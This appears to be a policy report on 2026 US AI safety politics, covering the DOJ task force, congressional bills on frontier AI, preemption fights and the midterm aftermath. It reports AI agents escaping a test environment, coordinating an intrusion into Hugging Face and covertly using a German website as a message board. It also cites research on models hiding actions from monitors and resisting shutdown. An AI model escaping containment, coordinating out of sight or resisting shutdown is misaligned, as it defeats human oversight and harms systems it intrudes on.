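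The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its jobs include coordinating investigations, setting enforcement priorities and advising on bills that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The department described the danger as misuse by foreign governments, criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud. The task force also took over the staff and open cases of an AI task force that the department had created in January, largely to challenge state AI laws in court. The same unit therefore includes lawyers who may sue over rules like California's and lawyers who will prosecute people for hacking with AI.

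One of its leaders, Stephen Weiss, went slightly further than the memorandum. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, he said the department would press companies to keep safeguards on how their systems behave. Prosecutors can do that by treating good safeguards as a reason for leniency, but they would first need a crime to investigate.

### How long executive policies last

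Officials can make policy without a vote in Congress, and several of these policies ended quickly. Biden's requirement that developers report their largest models lasted less than fifteen months. The diffusion rule lasted four months and never took full effect. Policies can also end without a change of president. Trump's officials kept the H20 out of China for about three months and the two Anthropic models off the market for eighteen days.

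The 2022 chip controls have lasted much longer, although the H200 decision weakened them. CAISI has also survived, with a new name and a narrower purpose. Trump's officials rejected much of what Biden's officials believed about AI, but they had a reason to keep both, since chip controls and tests of foreign models also help the US compete with China. Advice seems to last longest when the next administration has a use for it, even if its officials dislike the people who gave it.

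Researchers who worry about loss of control have no policy with that kind of protection. The September 2026 accord comes closest to addressing their concern, but any of the six companies can stop following it. Clayton's force has 120 days to report on AI risks and recommend federal action, so its report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with his appointment. According to the Wall Street Journal, the force's charter includes finding ways to improve the response to AI incidents under existing legal authorities. If Clayton decides that developers need a binding duty to keep their systems under control, he will probably have to ask Congress for it.

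## How the incidents of 2026 changed the debate in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several binding duties for frontier AI developers in 2026 but had enacted none by early December. Legislators and researchers reacted to the same alarming incidents that year, which helps show how much of the difference between the two groups comes from missing information.

In April, before the most serious incidents, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. AP reported that James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, William Timmons about pornographic deepfakes, and Yassamin Ansari about energy use and AI's role in the Iran war. Eric Burlison compared an automated factory to *Star Trek* and asked how a district could attract AI companies. Then Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously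 engineering our own destruction".

Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Hodan Omaar worked in 2023, told members he didn't think AI would kill them, but he wanted serious federal money for safety research. Crane already accepted that extinction was a fit subject for Congress. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place before "the house is on fire".

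### The hack and the resignation

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, connected to the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Hundreds of agents had coordinated the intrusion, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. In September, Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had earlier taken over a German website and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known about the takeover for weeks (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

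Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion with the testing group METR, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was comparing the agents' behaviour with a scenario in which AI systems first take over the company that built them. An aide could easily mistake her figure for a 50 per cent chance of takeover.

Some legislators treated the intrusion mainly as a hack with a victim and a company to hold responsible. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that he and Chris Murphy also proposed letting victims sue over hacking by AI agents, as did Representative Lori Trahan in her CLAIM Act. Liability gives developers a reason to contain their agents, but it does less about the secret coordination that alarmed Cotra,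 since nobody can sue over that until it causes a loss.

Congress was mostly away in August. Sanders, Trahan and Greg Casar each called for hearings, and 20 representatives signed a letter asking for them. A congressional staffer told Irwin that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void".

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares in the company. He wrote that people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action.

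The intrusion had shown what developers' systems could do, while Coxon's warning was about what developers believe. Yet *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that people close to the Senate's talks on a safety bill gave his resignation as the main motive for it. Members may find it easier to act on a simple warning from a researcher who gave up money to make it than on a technical account of agents in a test. Coxon also spoke just as members were returning from recess, after weeks of news about rogue agents, so the effects of his warning and the intrusion are hard to separate.

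A policy adviser told the Wall Street Journal (in an article carried by Hindustan Times) that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Senators had invited the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell to the 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios, but few senators came, so the adviser may have been right about most senators.

Not everyone believed Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz called the danger "scary stuff" on television, but he and the investor David Sacks also shared posts with questions about whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The Democrat favoured a special committee on AI because "it would be a waste" to have their own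 staff learn the subject in depth.

### The company leaders and the closed briefing

In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. They did not agree on what Congress should do. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. Three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had emailed congressional offices asking them to pass basic safety legislation.

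Sanders invited senators of both parties to a closed one-hour briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Cotra and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. No company was due to speak. Cotra could describe an actual incident, which nobody at the 2023 forum could have done. But all three speakers were already worried about advanced AI, so a sceptical senator would have had to look elsewhere for the opposing case.

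### What the bills would do

Four proposals received the most attention. They differ in what developers must do, who enforces it and when the government can step in.

| Proposal | Main duty | Enforcer | What lets the government intervene | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside checks | Mainly the Commerce Department and attorneys general | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it, so far without Obernolte |
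| Klobuchar–Cruz bill | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe | Commerce secretary | Under negotiation | No agreed bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Department of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Don't build superintelligence; pause advanced development | A new federal regulator would write the rules | What a system can do | Introduced in September |

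**The Obernolte–Trahan bill.** In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of their Great American AI Act. Besides frontier models, its 269 pages covered jobs, cybersecurity and research (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

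The bill uses training compute roughly as Heim and Koessler recommended, as a filter for who must produce evidence. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, sets out three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, an outside organisation must continually assess whether their precautions are good enough.

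This goes further than the Illinois law, whose auditors check a company against its own standards. But the bill defines "good enough" as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to estimate a small chance of disaster, and surveys show that people can't do this consistently.

The bill's thresholds also have two familiar weaknesses. Officials could raise the compute threshold but could not lower it as training methods improve, and the revenue tests would keep a well-funded laboratory out of the higher tiers if it had no product. A safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

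The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days at a time after a full finding. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Unless officials gave a different reason, that limit might prevent a repeat of June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to get two Anthropic models switched off. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since circulated its own draft bill, under which the department would first have to persuade a federal judge. A judge could stop an arbitrary order but might also delay an urgent one.

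The Klobuchar–Cruz bill is based on research about misuse, because Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were concerned mainly with nuclear and biological threats that AI makes easier to carry out. Developers would test models with government experts. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators debated a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models.

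The commerce secretary would have to decide which precautions are enough, as someone would have had to under the reasonable-care standard in California's SB 1047. If the secretary accepted whatever the companies already do, the companies would in effect be policing themselves, as the critics feared.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. But the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure. The intrusion therefore drew attention to an existing draft and probably didn't inspire it.

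The bill is based on research showing that models sometimes hide what they are doing or resist correction. It would require developers to be able to cut off users, stop a system from running and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to take these steps after an incident, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitor, interfering with a shutdown or pursuing a goal nobody intended. Unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage would also count as an incident. A developer that defied an order could be fined $20 million a day.

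The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from them the year before. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the threshold would be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If computing became half as expensive, the threshold would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26, even if no one had judged larger models to be safer. The department would have to update the definitions every year, which would give it a chance to correct this.

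The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Some exemption for tests makes sense, because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown and shouldn't have to report an emergency each time they succeed. A narrower exemption could end once a system acts outside the test environment.

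Rep. Ted Lieu's office also acknowledges in *AI Kill Switch Bill* that the bill doesn't cover models that anyone can download. A kill switch is also no help if nobody knows it is time to use it, and OpenAI's agents used the German site for two months.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. His bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. The bill is based on a claim Malo Bourgon of MIRI made to the Senate in 2023 that nobody knows how to control AI that surpasses people.

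It is hard to say what the ban covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, includes systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and some people would say that models already on sale do this. Crowell & Moring report that the definition includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to stop it. OpenAI's agents had already shown that they could enter secured systems without permission, so the bill could ban existing systems if one criterion were enough. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer might learn that it had broken the law only after training the model. The pause would reduce that problem by stopping the training first, but it would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

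In December 2024, the House task force led by Obernolte and Lieu left AI agents that escape human control out of its report. In July 2026, each leader introduced a bipartisan bill that named loss of control as a danger, though they still disagreed about what should happen to state laws.

### Preemption

A federal law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same subject. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than the federal rule, or a floor, which bars them from demanding less. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. If Congress set a seven-day deadline, a ceiling would weaken New York's rule, while a floor would leave New York's rule alone and tighten California's.

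Technology companies wanted federal limits on state AI laws before Congress had any serious safety bill to attach them to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives this history along with a trade association's estimate that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

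Preemption shapes every negotiation because many companies want it in return for accepting federal duties. Legislators who support state laws would be trading rules already in force for federal ones that a later administration might barely enforce. The June draft offered companies a three-year ban on state rules for AI development. It would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. People with no particular view on catastrophic risk therefore had a reason to oppose a bill about it. The House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours.

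Republicans are divided too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wrote a frontier AI bill that died after the White House called it "unfixable". He joined 202 other state lawmakers in a letter against the three-year ban (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel on 1 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association, replied that companies need a consistent national approach and that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most.

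The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the ceiling to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan proposed a floor instead. That would satisfy many Democrats, but Obernolte had not agreed to it by 1 December. A floor would also require someone to decide whether a state law is "more protective" if, for example, it demands faster incident reports but weaker audits, a problem raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

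### Why Congress didn't act in September

When the Senate returned on 14 September, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a data centre bill. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the elections as "essentially shut". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Klobuchar–Cruz talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a bill.

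The election also gave Democrats a reason to wait. Several of them talked about dealing with AI in 2027, when they hoped to control the agenda. If they expected to win, they had less reason to accept a compromise on preemption a few weeks before the election.

Existing committees were another obstacle. Lieu and Bill Foster wanted a House select committee on AI, and Ruben Gallego proposed one for the Senate. A select committee could bring together work now scattered among committees on security, commerce and energy, but the chairs of those committees would lose some control. Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Incoming Democratic chairs in the House also lobbied against the idea.

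Johnson also argued against acting quickly, telling CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He could make that argument whether or not he believed Coxon. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, heard the same warnings but wanted a special session.

Better technical briefings would not have removed most of these obstacles. Klobuchar and Cruz both said publicly that they were alarmed, but they still couldn't agree on a text. Obernolte and Lieu spent most of a year studying AI together and then took different sides on preemption. But members had some control over the calendar, since House leaders had cut two weeks from the session so that members could campaign. Leaders who thought extinction within a decade was likely would probably have found the time, so disbelief may explain part of the delay even where nobody gave it as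 a reason.

### After the election

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question did not separate AI from data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills and local construction more than about losing control of AI.

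Congress has kept the same priorities in its post-election session. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and the cost of data centres to electricity customers. Members of both parties also want to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill, after allegations that a major Nvidia customer helped restricted chips reach China. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, support adding the controls.

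None of the four proposals had come to a floor vote by early December. Lieu wanted the House to pass his shutdown bill before this Congress ends on 3 January, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Trahan had published a summary but not the full text of her revised bill, which would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Cruz hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, when he will no longer chair the Commerce Committee.

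The new Democratic majorities are too small to pass a safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override the veto. A partisan FRONTIER Act with a floor might therefore pass the House but not the Senate.

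Supporters of stricter AI rules will have more power in January. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, enters the House with plans for independently verified federal safety standards. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants outside audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Moran, Don Beyer and George Whitesides have started a House caucus that plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response.

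Congress can investigate without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can refuse for now, but Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas starting in January.
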